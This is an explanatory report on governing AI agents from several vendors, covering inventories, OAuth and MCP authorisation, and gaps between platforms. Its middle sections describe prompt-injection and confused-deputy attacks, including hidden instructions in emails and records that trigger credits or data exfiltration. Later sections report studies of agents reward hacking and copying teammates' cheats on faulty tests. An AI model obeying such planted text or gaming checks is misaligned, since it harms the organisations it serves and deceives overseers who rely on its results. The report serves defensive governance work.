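# Governing AI agents from several vendors: inventories, identity and permissions

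## What an agent estate is, and how agents get access to systems

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. Organisations use agents to manage calendars, answer customers, match invoices and write software, and many now run agents from several vendors at once. An organisation's agent estate is all the agents that act in or on its systems, whoever built or runs them. Governing that estate means keeping a record of the agents, giving each one an identity, limiting what it may do, and being able to trace and stop it. Vendors supply some of these controls, but usually only for their own platform, meaning the product in which customers build, run or manage that vendor's agents.

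The definition excludes conventional automation and chatbots that only produce text. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online sign-in), limits the term to software that acts on decisions a model makes while it runs. A conventional program receives clicks and form entries, which record fairly exactly what the user wants. An agent may receive a spoken sentence with a scanned invoice, or a long email thread with a short instruction on top, and must work out from that both its task and how much authority it has. The same input can also lead to different actions on different occasions. An administrator can list in advance everything a payroll script will do, but can at best estimate what an agent will do.

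### The parts of an agent

The model, usually a large language model (LLM), interprets the task and selects the next step. Its instructions include the system prompt, which is a standing text written by the developer, and whatever the user types. Tools are functions the agent uses to reach other systems. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval tools, which search or read, from execution tools, which change something, such as by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Either kind may come from a third party instead of the agent's developer. Memory holds earlier steps and stored facts, sometimes across many sessions. Credentials are the keys and tokens that give the agent access to other systems.

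These parts change independently. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that two deployments of the same model may behave differently because their instructions, tools and credentials differ. A security team that knows only which model a product contains therefore knows very little about what the product can access. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a task, which adds agents to the estate that no one individually installed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from agencies in five countries, treats these sub-agents as part of the same system.

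How much of an agent an organisation controls depends on where the agent comes from. An organisation that builds an agent in-house writes its instructions, selects its tools and issues its credentials, though it commonly rents the model. When an agent is embedded in purchased software, the vendor makes most of those choices and can change them in an update, while the customer decides which functions to switch on and what data the agent can use. A third-party agent is run by another organisation but has access to the first organisation's systems or data. The supplier controls everything inside the agent, so the first organisation controls only its access.

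### An invented example: a manufacturer with four agents

A fictional food manufacturer has all of these. Its office assistant comes from vendor A, its customer-records agent comes from vendor B, and its own staff built a finance agent on cloud C. Supplier D, a logistics company, runs an agent that places orders in the manufacturer's systems. The companies, permissions and sums in this example are invented.

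| Agent | Who built and runs it | What it may read | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Vendor A, inside its office software | Mail, calendar and files that the employee using it may open | Draft documents, send mail for the employee, book meetings, put questions to the customer-records agent |
| Customer-records agent | Vendor B, inside its customer-records product | Customer contacts, orders, complaints and incoming customer mail | Update records, answer customers, send credit requests to the finance agent |
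| Finance agent | The manufacturer's staff, on cloud C | Invoices, purchase orders, supplier bank details and credit requests | Match invoices to orders, issue customer credits up to €500, prepare payments for a person to release |
| Ordering agent | Supplier D, on its own systems | Stock levels and delivery schedules in the manufacturer's ordering system | Place transport and pallet orders up to €5,000 each |

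No agent here has access to everything. Supplier D's agent cannot open customer records, and the office assistant cannot pay anyone. But the permissions connect, because an order that supplier D's agent places becomes a purchase order that the finance agent reads, and a customer's complaint can lead to a credit.

### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Before a system lets any of these agents act, it has to establish who is calling (authentication) and what the caller may do (authorisation). Both concern principals, which are people, organisations or pieces of software that can hold permissions and be held to account for an action. An identity provider is a service that confirms who a user or agent is, usually for many systems at once. Systems that accept the same provider and rules form a trust domain. The manufacturer's mail, file store and ordering system are in one trust domain,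 and Supplier D's own systems are in another.

Authentication is more complicated when an agent works for a person. According to South, the service must verify that the agent is the software it claims to be, that the user is genuine, and that the user meant to give the agent these particular permissions. Giving an agent permissions in this way is called delegation, and the agent remains visible as a separate party acting on the user's behalf. In impersonation, the agent signs in as the user, so the service's records show only the user. If an agent with delegated permissions passes the task to another agent or a tool, authority is passed along a delegation chain, and each added link makes it harder to establish whose permission is being used.

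The common technical means of delegation is OAuth, a standard that predates AI agents by many years. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes OAuth as a set of specifications for generating, protecting and delivering authorisation tokens. A token is a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within stated limits and for a stated time. Its scope lists the operations it permits; "files:read", for instance, allows only reading. Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A thief can use a stolen one until it expires, so a short life and a narrow scope limit the possible damage.

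OAuth defines four roles. The resource owner, typically a human user, is the party whose data or authority the client would use. The client is the software that requests access, in this case the agent. The authorisation server authenticates the user and issues the token, and the resource server holds the data and accepts or rejects the token. One company may run both servers.

### One request, step by step

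The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP developer kits, a vendor's figure that counts downloads, not organisations. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes the host, which is the AI application, from the servers that offer it tools and data. The host creates a separate client to handle the connection to each server.

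Suppose an employee of the manufacturer asks the office assistant for the September production plan. The plan is in a file store with its own MCP server, and the assistant has never connected to that server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces this kind of request under the July 2026 version of the protocol. In the manufacturer's case, the request would proceed as follows.

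1. The assistant's client sends the file store a request with no token. The server refuses it with the web status code 401 ("unauthorized") and supplies the address of a short document that lists the authorisation servers it trusts. The refusal should also name the scope required, here "files:read".

2. The client fetches that document and then looks up the authorisation server, which in this case belongs to the manufacturer's identity provider. It now has the addresses it needs without anyone having typed them in.

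3. The client identifies itself. Administrators may have registered it beforehand. If they have not, it can give a web address at which the authorisation server finds a description of it. Such a description identifies the software but does not authenticate a particular running copy, one of several forms that an agent's identity can take.

4. The client opens the employee's browser at the authorisation server. The employee signs in, which is authentication, and approves read access for the assistant, which is delegation. The client's request names the file store as the one service for which it wants the token.

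5. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for an access token. To do so it must also present a secret that it generated before the browser opened, so a thief who intercepts the code alone cannot use it.

6. With the token attached, the client requests the file store's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in plain language and the inputs the tool expects. The model selects one, perhaps called "read_file", and fills in the file's name, and the client sends this call with the same token.

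7. The file store checks the token, as it must on every request. A trusted authorisation server must have issued it, for this file store and no other; it must not have expired; and its scope must cover reading. The file store may apply rules of its own as well. If the checks succeed, it returns the plan and the assistant can answer the employee.

If the employee then asks the assistant to correct a figure in the plan, the read-only token is not enough. The server returns a different refusal, code 403, which specifies the missing scope, and the client goes back to the authorisation server for a token that includes it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says the client should keep its existing scopes when it requests the new token, so an assistant's permissions tend to grow over a long task.

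The file store must check that the token was issued for it, because several servers may trust the same identity provider. Without that check, a malicious server could take a token it received and use it at another server. For the same reason, an MCP server may not forward a caller's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* adds that if it did, the other service could log the wrong party as the source of a request. If the file store depends on a separate storage service, it must get its own credential for that connection. This was still largely done with custom code when South surveyed the field in October 2025.

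Plenty of agent traffic does not follow this sequence. Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can comply with the protocol without checking anything. A server that runs on the user's own machine normally takes its credentials from that machine's settings instead of going through OAuth. An agent that works without a user present, such as the manufacturer's finance agent matching invoices overnight, can obtain a token in its own name without any employee approving it at the time. Agents that directly operate a web browser or screen bypass these controls. Tokens that have to work in another organisation's trust domain create further difficulties.

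Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) also specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that each server receives only the part it needs. This protects the employee's privacy and keeps one server from reading another's data. As a result, the file store can record that the assistant read the production plan, but usually not the sentence that led it to do so.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) adds a common way for one agent to give work to another. An agent publishes a card that sets out what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send it tasks (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). The delegating agent can follow the state of the task and collect the result, but it cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

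### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A valid token shows that someone granted a permission, but not that they wanted the particular action the agent is using it for. Dissanayaka observes that OAuth records consent once, while the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never pictured. Two long-standing concerns in agent security follow from this.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text it is processing as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this example in his December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The attack is possible because a language model continues the text it is given, and nothing inside it firmly separates the developer's instructions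 from the material it is supposed to process. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by keeping commands and data apart. David C thinks that a similar fix may never exist for language models, and that developers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging.

The attacker does not need an account on the system. Kim and colleagues call the attack direct when the hostile text arrives in the user's input, and indirect when the attacker plants it in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves. They also describe attackers writing instructions into the names and descriptions of tools. In the manufacturer's case, those instructions would reach the model at the sixth step above, before the assistant had opened any files.

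A confused deputy is a privileged party that a less privileged one manipulates into acting on its behalf. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker breaks into a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then approves payments with the agent's much broader permissions. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The problem is older than AI, and developers can usually fix it in ordinary software. But David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", and that prompt injection is therefore best understood as exploiting a confused deputy that no one can fully fix.

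Suppose a customer of the manufacturer emails a complaint and hides in it an instruction to request a €400 credit. The customer-records agent reads the email and sends the request to the finance agent, both of which it is permitted to do. The sum is under the €500 limit, so no person has to approve it. Every token could be genuine, unexpired and correctly scoped, and the credit would still go out, because the token checks don't examine where the instruction came from.

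## Why oversight inside one platform misses what happens across several

An agent platform gives its customer the most control over agents that run inside it. The vendor's software starts those agents and carries their tool calls, so it can list the agents, log or block each call, and shut an agent down. For example, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, gives administrators ready-made searches for agents that are shared with the whole organisation or that work without sign-in (Microsoft, 2026). It also scans for risky settings when people design and publish an agent.

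Other vendors document similar controls. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposal for keeping control when a company changes agent provider, compares the public documentation of seven products without testing them. Microsoft's Agent 365 gives agents identities and lets administrators manage their tools centrally. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore checks tool calls against the customer's policy and blocks those that fail if the customer has chosen enforcement rather than logging only. Salesforce's Agentforce exports traces of agent sessions. Coverage can also be incomplete inside a single platform. AgentCore's policy check applies to MCP tool calls, but not to requests for the prompts and reference material that MCP servers can also supply.

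South similarly concluded in 2025 that sign-in and permission methods worked well for one agent using several tools in one trust domain, but had significant gaps once agents crossed into another. The fictional manufacturer's agents routinely cross between platforms, and five things can go wrong when they do.

### The view ends at the platform's edge

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant about the status of a supermarket's complaint. The assistant asks the customer-records agent, which looks up the complaint, finds it unresolved and requests a €300 credit from the finance agent. Vendor A's log contains a question and an answer. Vendor B's log contains the assistant's question, some look-ups and a credit request. Cloud C's log contains the request and the credit. Nobody has a record that covers everything from the employee's question to the credit, and unless the three platforms pass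 along a common reference number, staff will have to reconstruct the sequence from timestamps.

The power to stop an agent has the same limit. If an administrator shuts down the office assistant a second after it asks its question, the customer-records agent carries on with the task. The manufacturer can cut off supplier D's access to its ordering system, but it cannot switch off the supplier's agent, which may keep using stock figures it has already read. According to the research firm Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, a customer using a third-party agent gets a boundary on what the agent can do and some claims about its behaviour, but no evidence of how the agent produces that behaviour.

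*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes closed multi-agent systems, which run under one set of management controls, from open ones, in which agents from different developers work together. The manufacturer has an open system, but each of its vendors supplies tools for a closed one.

### One permission word, several meanings

A company might try to apply common rules across these platforms, such as "agents may read staff chats but not write in them", but "read" has no common meaning. Connect2id's *How to define and manage OAuth 2.0 scopes* explains that OAuth specifies how to write a scope but leaves its meaning to whoever runs the service. Slack's "im:read" permission gives an app basic information about direct messages, according to Slack's *im:read scope*. Reading the messages themselves takes a different permission, which Slack's *im:history scope* describes.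 In Microsoft Teams, "Chat.Read" does cover the messages, and an app that needs only names and members should have "Chat.ReadBasic". BigPanda, a vendor whose incident assistant uses the Teams permissions, quotes these definitions from Microsoft.

Suppose the manufacturer's sales staff use Slack and its factory staff use Teams. A security officer checks what "read" means in Slack, sees that it reveals no messages, and allows it for all agents on both systems. In Teams, the same permission lets an agent read the content of every chat where its app is installed. Both systems would show that the agents comply with the rule.

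"Approved" varies even more. Majid compared what a favourable decision covers in five designs:

| Design | What one approval covers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | One particular tool call |
| OpenAI Codex | One command, or a category of commands for a session |
| Claude Code | Any tool call that matches a configured rule |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | A tool call that the customer's policy allows, without any human consent |
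| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (a published design) | One exact action, until the approval expires |

All of these are reasonable in their own setting, but problems start when one product passes the word to another. Say vendor B's product lets a service employee approve "customer credits" once for a whole session. Its agent then sends the finance agent a request for €800, marked "approved", although no one has checked that request. The manufacturer's own developers assumed this mark meant a person had checked the customer and the sum, so they programmed the finance agent to issue such credits even above €500.

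Majid points out a similar ambiguity in "failed". If a connection drops after a request goes out, the receiving system may still have acted on it. One product might log this as a failure and another as an unknown outcome. If the customer-records agent gets no reply to a credit request and treats that as a failure, it may repeat the request, and the customer may get two credits.

### Permissions that are safe apart can combine

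Even with a common vocabulary, permissions that look safe one agent at a time can be unsafe together. Take two of the manufacturer's agents. The customer-records agent can read customer records and reply to a customer at the address on file, but it cannot send mail to anyone else. The office assistant can send mail to any address, but cannot open customer records. The manufacturer now lets the customer-records agent pass tasks to the assistant, so that it can arrange sales visits. The permissions form a small graph with three arrows:

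| From | To | Permission | Whose platform checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Customer-records agent | Read records | Vendor B |
| Customer-records agent | Office assistant | Pass on a task | Vendor B when it leaves, vendor A when it arrives |
| Office assistant | Any outside address | Send mail | Vendor A |

Customer records can leave the company along the path the arrows show from top to bottom. A hidden instruction in a complaint or a simple misunderstanding could start this. The customer-records agent would pass the assistant a list of customers and ask it to email the list to some address. Vendor B's platform would accurately report that its agent read records it was allowed to read, passed on a task and sent no outside email. Vendor A's platform would report, also accurately, that its assistant opened no customer records and sent one email.

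An agent's combined authority is everything it can do through its own permissions and through permitted hand-offs to other agents. To work it out, an analyst starts with the agent's own permissions and adds what it can obtain from each agent to which it may pass tasks. The analyst then does the same for those agents' hand-offs, stopping when a round adds nothing new. The customer-records agent's combined authority includes sending mail anywhere and issuing credits of up to €500. It does not include preparing supplier payments, because the finance agent accepts only credit requests from the customer-records agent. Combined authority is an upper limit on what could happen, and narrowing the kinds of task an agent accepts lowers that limit.

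The analyst has to count the answers agents give one another as well as the tasks they assign. Even before the manufacturer added the new link, the assistant could put questions to the customer-records agent, so it could have asked for the list and mailed the answer. The graph should also include shared folders, because agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that one agent may write something to shared storage that another uses much later.

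Arrows are not enough when an outcome needs two things at once. The finance agent prepares a payment only if an invoice matches an order. Supplier D has always been able to send invoices, and its agent can now place orders as well. Supplier D can therefore produce both documents, and the employee who releases the payment will see that they match.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal proof that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden result and yet reach it together. The proof needs only two capabilities, *u*₁ and *u*₂, a forbidden result *f*, and one rule: whoever has both *u*₁ and *u*₂ gets *f*. Spera defines the closure of a set, written cl, as everything obtainable by applying the rules again and again until nothing new appears. In this case:

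- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}

A diagram of single arrows between these three items cannot represent this, because any arrow leading to *f* would have to start at *u*₁ or *u*₂, which would wrongly mark one of the agents as dangerous by itself. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of escalation for decades. Spera's useful addition is a fast procedure for computing the closure of a real configuration, but it finds only combinations for which someone has written a rule. In 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results together. Such steps are evidently common in agents' work, but the figure does not measure how often they cause harm.

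*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) warns that a diagram can also make safeguards look more independent than they are when components share administration, updates or recovery. If the same administrator account can reconfigure the ordering system and the finance agent, anyone who steals that account can defeat the safeguards in both.

Security teams usually review agents one at a time, so they miss these combinations. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes a mismatch in which permission is given to individual agents but assurance is needed for the whole population of agents. The failure does not depend on clever or malicious AI, and the paper places it in a line of research on permission systems dating back to 1976.

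### Agents accept output without checking its source

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that before a system allows an action, it needs information about who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the request came from. In the earlier example of the €400 credit, the finance agent had only the first kind of information, because nothing in the request showed that a customer's email had prompted it.

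In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example, other agents had come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trusted it implicitly. *SoK* (2025) warns that faulty or hostile output can spread from one agent to the next.

The security firm AppOmni found this weakness in Now Assist, a set of AI agents in ServiceNow's software for help desks and other internal services. The agents can find one another and share work. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, under the default settings, text planted in a record could lead a harmless agent to pass a task to a more powerful one, which could then copy data or change records. This was possible even with the product's protection against prompt injection switched on. The agents normally ran with the permissions of the user who started the task, not those of the person who planted the text. ServiceNow replied that the system works as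 intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

ServiceNow's customers can reduce the risk by putting agents in separate teams and requiring a person to supervise the powerful ones. The manufacturer has no equivalent setting that covers all its agents, because vendor A's administrator cannot assign vendor B's agent to a team.

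Agents that accept one another's work unchecked can also copy bad behavior from it, even without an attacker. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents copy reward hacking from their teammates. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. The study included 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent.

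The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade code tailored to the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, stop and report the problem, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required. In many of the experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

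When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat deterred other agents less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

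The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. No agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

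The study offers limited evidence about estates with several vendors, because fourteen of the experiments, including the networks, used a single OpenAI model, and no team combined live agents from different vendors. The models also behaved very differently. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Researchers at Meta and Duke University provide more direct evidence in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). They trained small open models until they learned to fool the testing software, then showed between three and ten of those models' submissions to other companies' models as reference code. When the trick resembled ordinary test configuration, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 69–77% of its own submissions and Claude Opus 4.7 in 52–85%,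 while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used it in fewer than 1%. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Opus 4.7 used a cruder trick in more than 28% of submissions.

Cheating can pass between models from different vendors, at least in programming. The vendor's name doesn't reliably predict which models will copy it. An Anthropic model resisted in Vaid's experiments and another copied freely in Hu's, while OpenAI's models did the reverse. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, and Hu and colleagues caution that a low copying rate may partly mean that a model failed to recognise or reproduce the trick. An organisation that uses several vendors' models might have some that pass a cheat on and some that stop it, but neither study measured which effect would be larger.

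The case history in vendor B's product is the manufacturer's closest equivalent to the shared record. Suppose the customer-records agent closes complaints by entering a meaningless reference number in a required field, and the software accepts it. Any other agent that works from the case history can then see the shortcut and that it worked. The experiments suggest that other agents could plausibly copy it, but they can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

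### Company-wide rules need a company-wide count

Some rules limit the total number of actions across all agents. In Forrester's example, a company allows one contact with each customer per day. Five agents, each responsible for a different product line, contact the same customer on the same day. The customer receives five messages, even though each agent has kept to the limit of one.

At the manufacturer, two agents are enough to break such a rule. The customer-records agent writes to a customer about a complaint in the morning, and in the afternoon the office assistant sends the same customer a price list on a salesperson's behalf. Vendor A's and vendor B's platforms each count one message, and neither has the combined count that the rule limits. Lowering either platform's limit would not help unless it barred one agent from writing to customers at all.

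A shared count is difficult to keep because every agent has to check it before sending, including agents that other companies run. The check and the update must happen as a single step, or two agents may both read zero and both send. The systems also have to recognise the same customer, who may be identified by an account number in vendor B's product and an email address in vendor A's.

Forrester gives two related cases that involve only one agent. In the first, a company caps each transaction at $1,000, and an agent asked to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000. In the second, an agent with permission to open individual customer records opens 200 of them and compiles a database that no employee would have permission to export. A single platform could catch both by keeping a running total, and Cloud C could catch a €2,000 credit split into four the same way. Forrester still considers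 its test cases unsolved by current products. Surapani and colleagues say the two main gaps in the field are limits on totals and checks at the moment an agent acts.

Companies can sometimes avoid a shared count by dividing a limit between agents in advance, although a limit of one message a day can't be divided this way. If the manufacturer allows €10,000 of customer credits a month, it can give two agents €5,000 each, but one may run out while the other has money left.

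### Would a single vendor solve the problem?

Buying its agents from one vendor would help a company a good deal, but it would not solve the whole problem. If vendor A replaced the manufacturer's customer-records and finance agents with its own, one log could record a request from the employee's question to the credit, and one administrator could stop all three agents. But supplier D's agent would still run elsewhere, as would any agent that an employee had connected without telling anyone.

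Differences in vocabulary would shrink but probably not disappear. Even within a single product, OpenAI's Codex, an approval can cover one command or a whole category of commands.

Combined permissions would be just as dangerous as before. The customer-records agent could still read records, the assistant could still send mail, and one could pass tasks to the other. Vendor A would at least have all the information it needed to calculate the agents' combined authority, but the manufacturer would have to ask whether its product did so. A single platform could also count its own agents' messages toward the daily contact limit, but only if the vendor had built that function, and it would still miss messages sent by outsiders. Forrester judges that no vendor currently provides end-to-end governance of agents.

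Misplaced trust between agents would remain even if they all came from one vendor. The ServiceNow weakness arose among one vendor's agents, and most of Vaid's results come from copies of one model. In a Google DeepMind case study led by Davide Paglieri, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on mathematical conjectures. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a hole in the proof checker, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Some of the agents audited the fakes and complained about them.

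Using one model everywhere may even make this worse, because its copies are likely to be vulnerable to the same attacks and share the same bad habits. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility after reviewing three incidents, two of which involved groups of agents from a single developer. There is still little evidence on large groups, and Anthropic, which has begun to study how agents interact, reports "a lot of uncertainty" about what happens at scale.

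The manufacturer would also lose the benefits of using several vendors. Companies usually do so, according to Majid, because another provider's agent may be more capable, cheaper or better suited to their data requirements. A company with one vendor has less bargaining power over price, and an outage or security flaw at that vendor affects all its agents at once. For a small firm with simple needs, having one log and one set of terms may well outweigh these drawbacks. The firm would still have to work out itself what its agents can do in combination and what its suppliers' agents can do in its systems.

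## Building an inventory of every agent in use

An organisation cannot limit or stop an agent it doesn't know about, so it needs an inventory, its own record of the agents in use, before it can apply other controls. Interviewed in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026), Andrew Obadiaru, security chief at the testing firm Cobalt, recommends finding the agents first, then mapping each one to the permissions it actually has. To build and maintain the inventory, staff decide what counts as one agent, collect records from several sources, merge duplicates, name an owner for each agent and keep comparing the list with what is running.

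### What counts as one agent

The word "agent" can refer to a definition, a deployed copy or a session. A definition is a set of instructions, tools and settings. A deployed copy is one installation of that definition, with its own permissions or its own place to run. A session is a single run of a copy. If 600 employees of the fictional manufacturer each have their own copy of the office assistant and start ten sessions in a day, the company has one definition, 600 copies and 6,000 sessions that day.

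Counts that mix these units can mislead. In September 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike announced that a Fortune 500 customer that had approved 300 agents found 18,000 on its devices after switching on a discovery tool. Columbus reports that the 18,000 included coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and that CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were unauthorised. The two figures may be in different units. A company that approves three coding agents for 6,000 developers has approved three definitions, but a device scan could find 18,000 copies, all authorised.

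For most purposes, one record per definition is enough, with a list of its copies. A definition needs separate records where its copies have different owners, permissions or data. If the manufacturer's German and Polish subsidiaries each ran the finance agent with access to their own bank details, someone might need to stop one copy but not the other, so each should have a record. Sessions belong in logs. Sub-agents may exist for only a few minutes, so the parent's record should list the kinds it can create. The identity system should handle identifiers for individual copies and sub-agents.

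The organisation also has to write down what it does not count as an agent. The questionnaire *AI Agent Security & Identity* defines agents as "automated, non-human systems acting on behalf of users or processes", which would include an ordinary payroll script. If two departments use different definitions, their lists can't be combined.

### Where to look

No single source covers the whole estate.

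| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform exports | Agents that people built or switched on in one vendor's product | Everything outside that product |
| Sign-in and OAuth grant records | Agents with their own accounts, and agents that employees connected to company data | Agents that sign in as an employee or use a long-lived key |
| Cloud bills | In-house agents that use models or computing on company accounts | Free tools, personal accounts, and models included in a software subscription |
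| Network logs | Traffic from company networks to known model providers and MCP servers | Agents in vendors' clouds, and staff working on other networks |
| Device scans | Coding agents, browser extensions and local MCP servers on managed computers | Agents in the cloud, and anything on personal devices |
| Purchasing records | Paid products and the vendors behind them | Free tools, and agent functions that a vendor adds to a product the company already has |
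| Supplier declarations | Third-party agents, and models inside purchased products | Whatever the supplier omits, does not know or has since changed |

Purchasing records are an obvious place to start an inventory, but they won't cover every agent. When asked where unknown agents had turned up, 51% of respondents to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, named internal automation or scripting environments, and 47% named LLM platforms. Business software with built-in automation and workflows created by developers were each named by 40%. Employees can often create agents in all of these places without buying anything.

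CrowdStrike, which sells device software, argues that devices are the best place to look because agents run there under the user's identity. That is a good reason to scan devices, since sign-in records would show only the user. But a device scan might find none of the manufacturer's four agents, which run in the clouds of vendors A and B, on cloud C and on supplier D's systems. CrowdStrike's chief executive also told Columbus that cloud systems need the same monitoring.

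Sign-in records and platform exports are usually the most efficient place to start because they include identifiers and permissions. Bills, network logs and scans can then show where to ask further questions. Staff may hide a useful tool if they expect to lose it, so a company will probably learn more by offering to review unlisted agents than by threatening to ban them. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends making registration part of creating an agent, so that anyone who builds a custom assistant or an autonomous workflow has to document its purpose, name an owner and submit its permissions for review.

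### Merging duplicates

The finance agent might have three entries: "invoice-matcher-prod" in cloud C's export, a numbered service account in the sign-in records and a charge for model use on the cloud bill. Staff should match entries by identifiers that systems issue, such as an OAuth client number or a cloud resource number, because people choose display names freely and reuse them. Where two sources share no identifier, a third may connect them. For instance, cloud C's settings show which service account the finance agent uses.

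Merging the records of two different agents is a worse mistake for security than leaving duplicates, because it can hide one of the agents, while duplicates inflate the count. Staff should keep the original entries attached to each merged record so that they can undo a wrong match.

### Estimating how many agents are still missing

The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Say one source finds 240 agents, a second finds 180, and 120 appear in both. The company has seen 240 + 180 − 120 = 300 different agents. The second source found 120 of the first source's 240, which is half. If it finds half of all agents, its own 180 must be half of the total:

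240 × 180 / 120 = 360

About 60 agents are therefore undetected. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true total could be from about 335 to 385 because of chance.

The main assumption in estimating the total number of agents from two overlapping lists is that an agent on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is often false for real sources. For example, platform exports and sign-in records are both more likely to include agents that someone set up through official channels. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low.

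The size of the error can be surprising. The following invented estate produces exactly the same three counts, although it has 450 agents:

| Group | Agents | First source finds | Second source finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 150 | 120 | 120 | 96 |
| Hard to find | 300 | 120 | 60 | 24 |
| Total | 450 | 240 | 180 | 120 |

The second source finds 80% of the easy agents and 20% of the hard ones, whether or not the first has found them, so the sources are independent within each group. The company still calculates a total of 360 agents, but both sources miss 150 instead of 60, including 144 from the hard group. The calculation leaves out agents that neither source could ever find, such as one on an employee's own laptop and personal account.

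The formula can also give too high a total. Device scans and cloud bills search different places, so few agents appear in both. Poor matching has the same effect. If staff fail to match 20 of the 120 shared agents, the estimate rises to 432, with 112 apparently missed by both searches.

A better second source is a thorough search of a few randomly chosen departments. If the search finds 40 agents and 30 of them are already on the company's list of 300, the list covers about three-quarters of the agents in use, which suggests a total of about 400. Any such estimate only helps a company decide whether to keep looking, because it doesn't show which agents are missing.

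### Surveys of unlisted agents

The Cloud Security Alliance announced in April 2026 that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems, based on an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

In its longer account, the alliance reports more narrowly that 82% of respondents had discovered "at least one AI agent or workflow" in the past year that security or IT staff had not known about. This figure counts a company that found one forgotten workflow the same as one that found hundreds of agents, and some workflows may not be agents. Of the respondents, 68% were also highly confident in their visibility. A company with a good discovery process would both find unknown agents and have some reason for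 confidence, so the two results need not be the contradiction the alliance sees.

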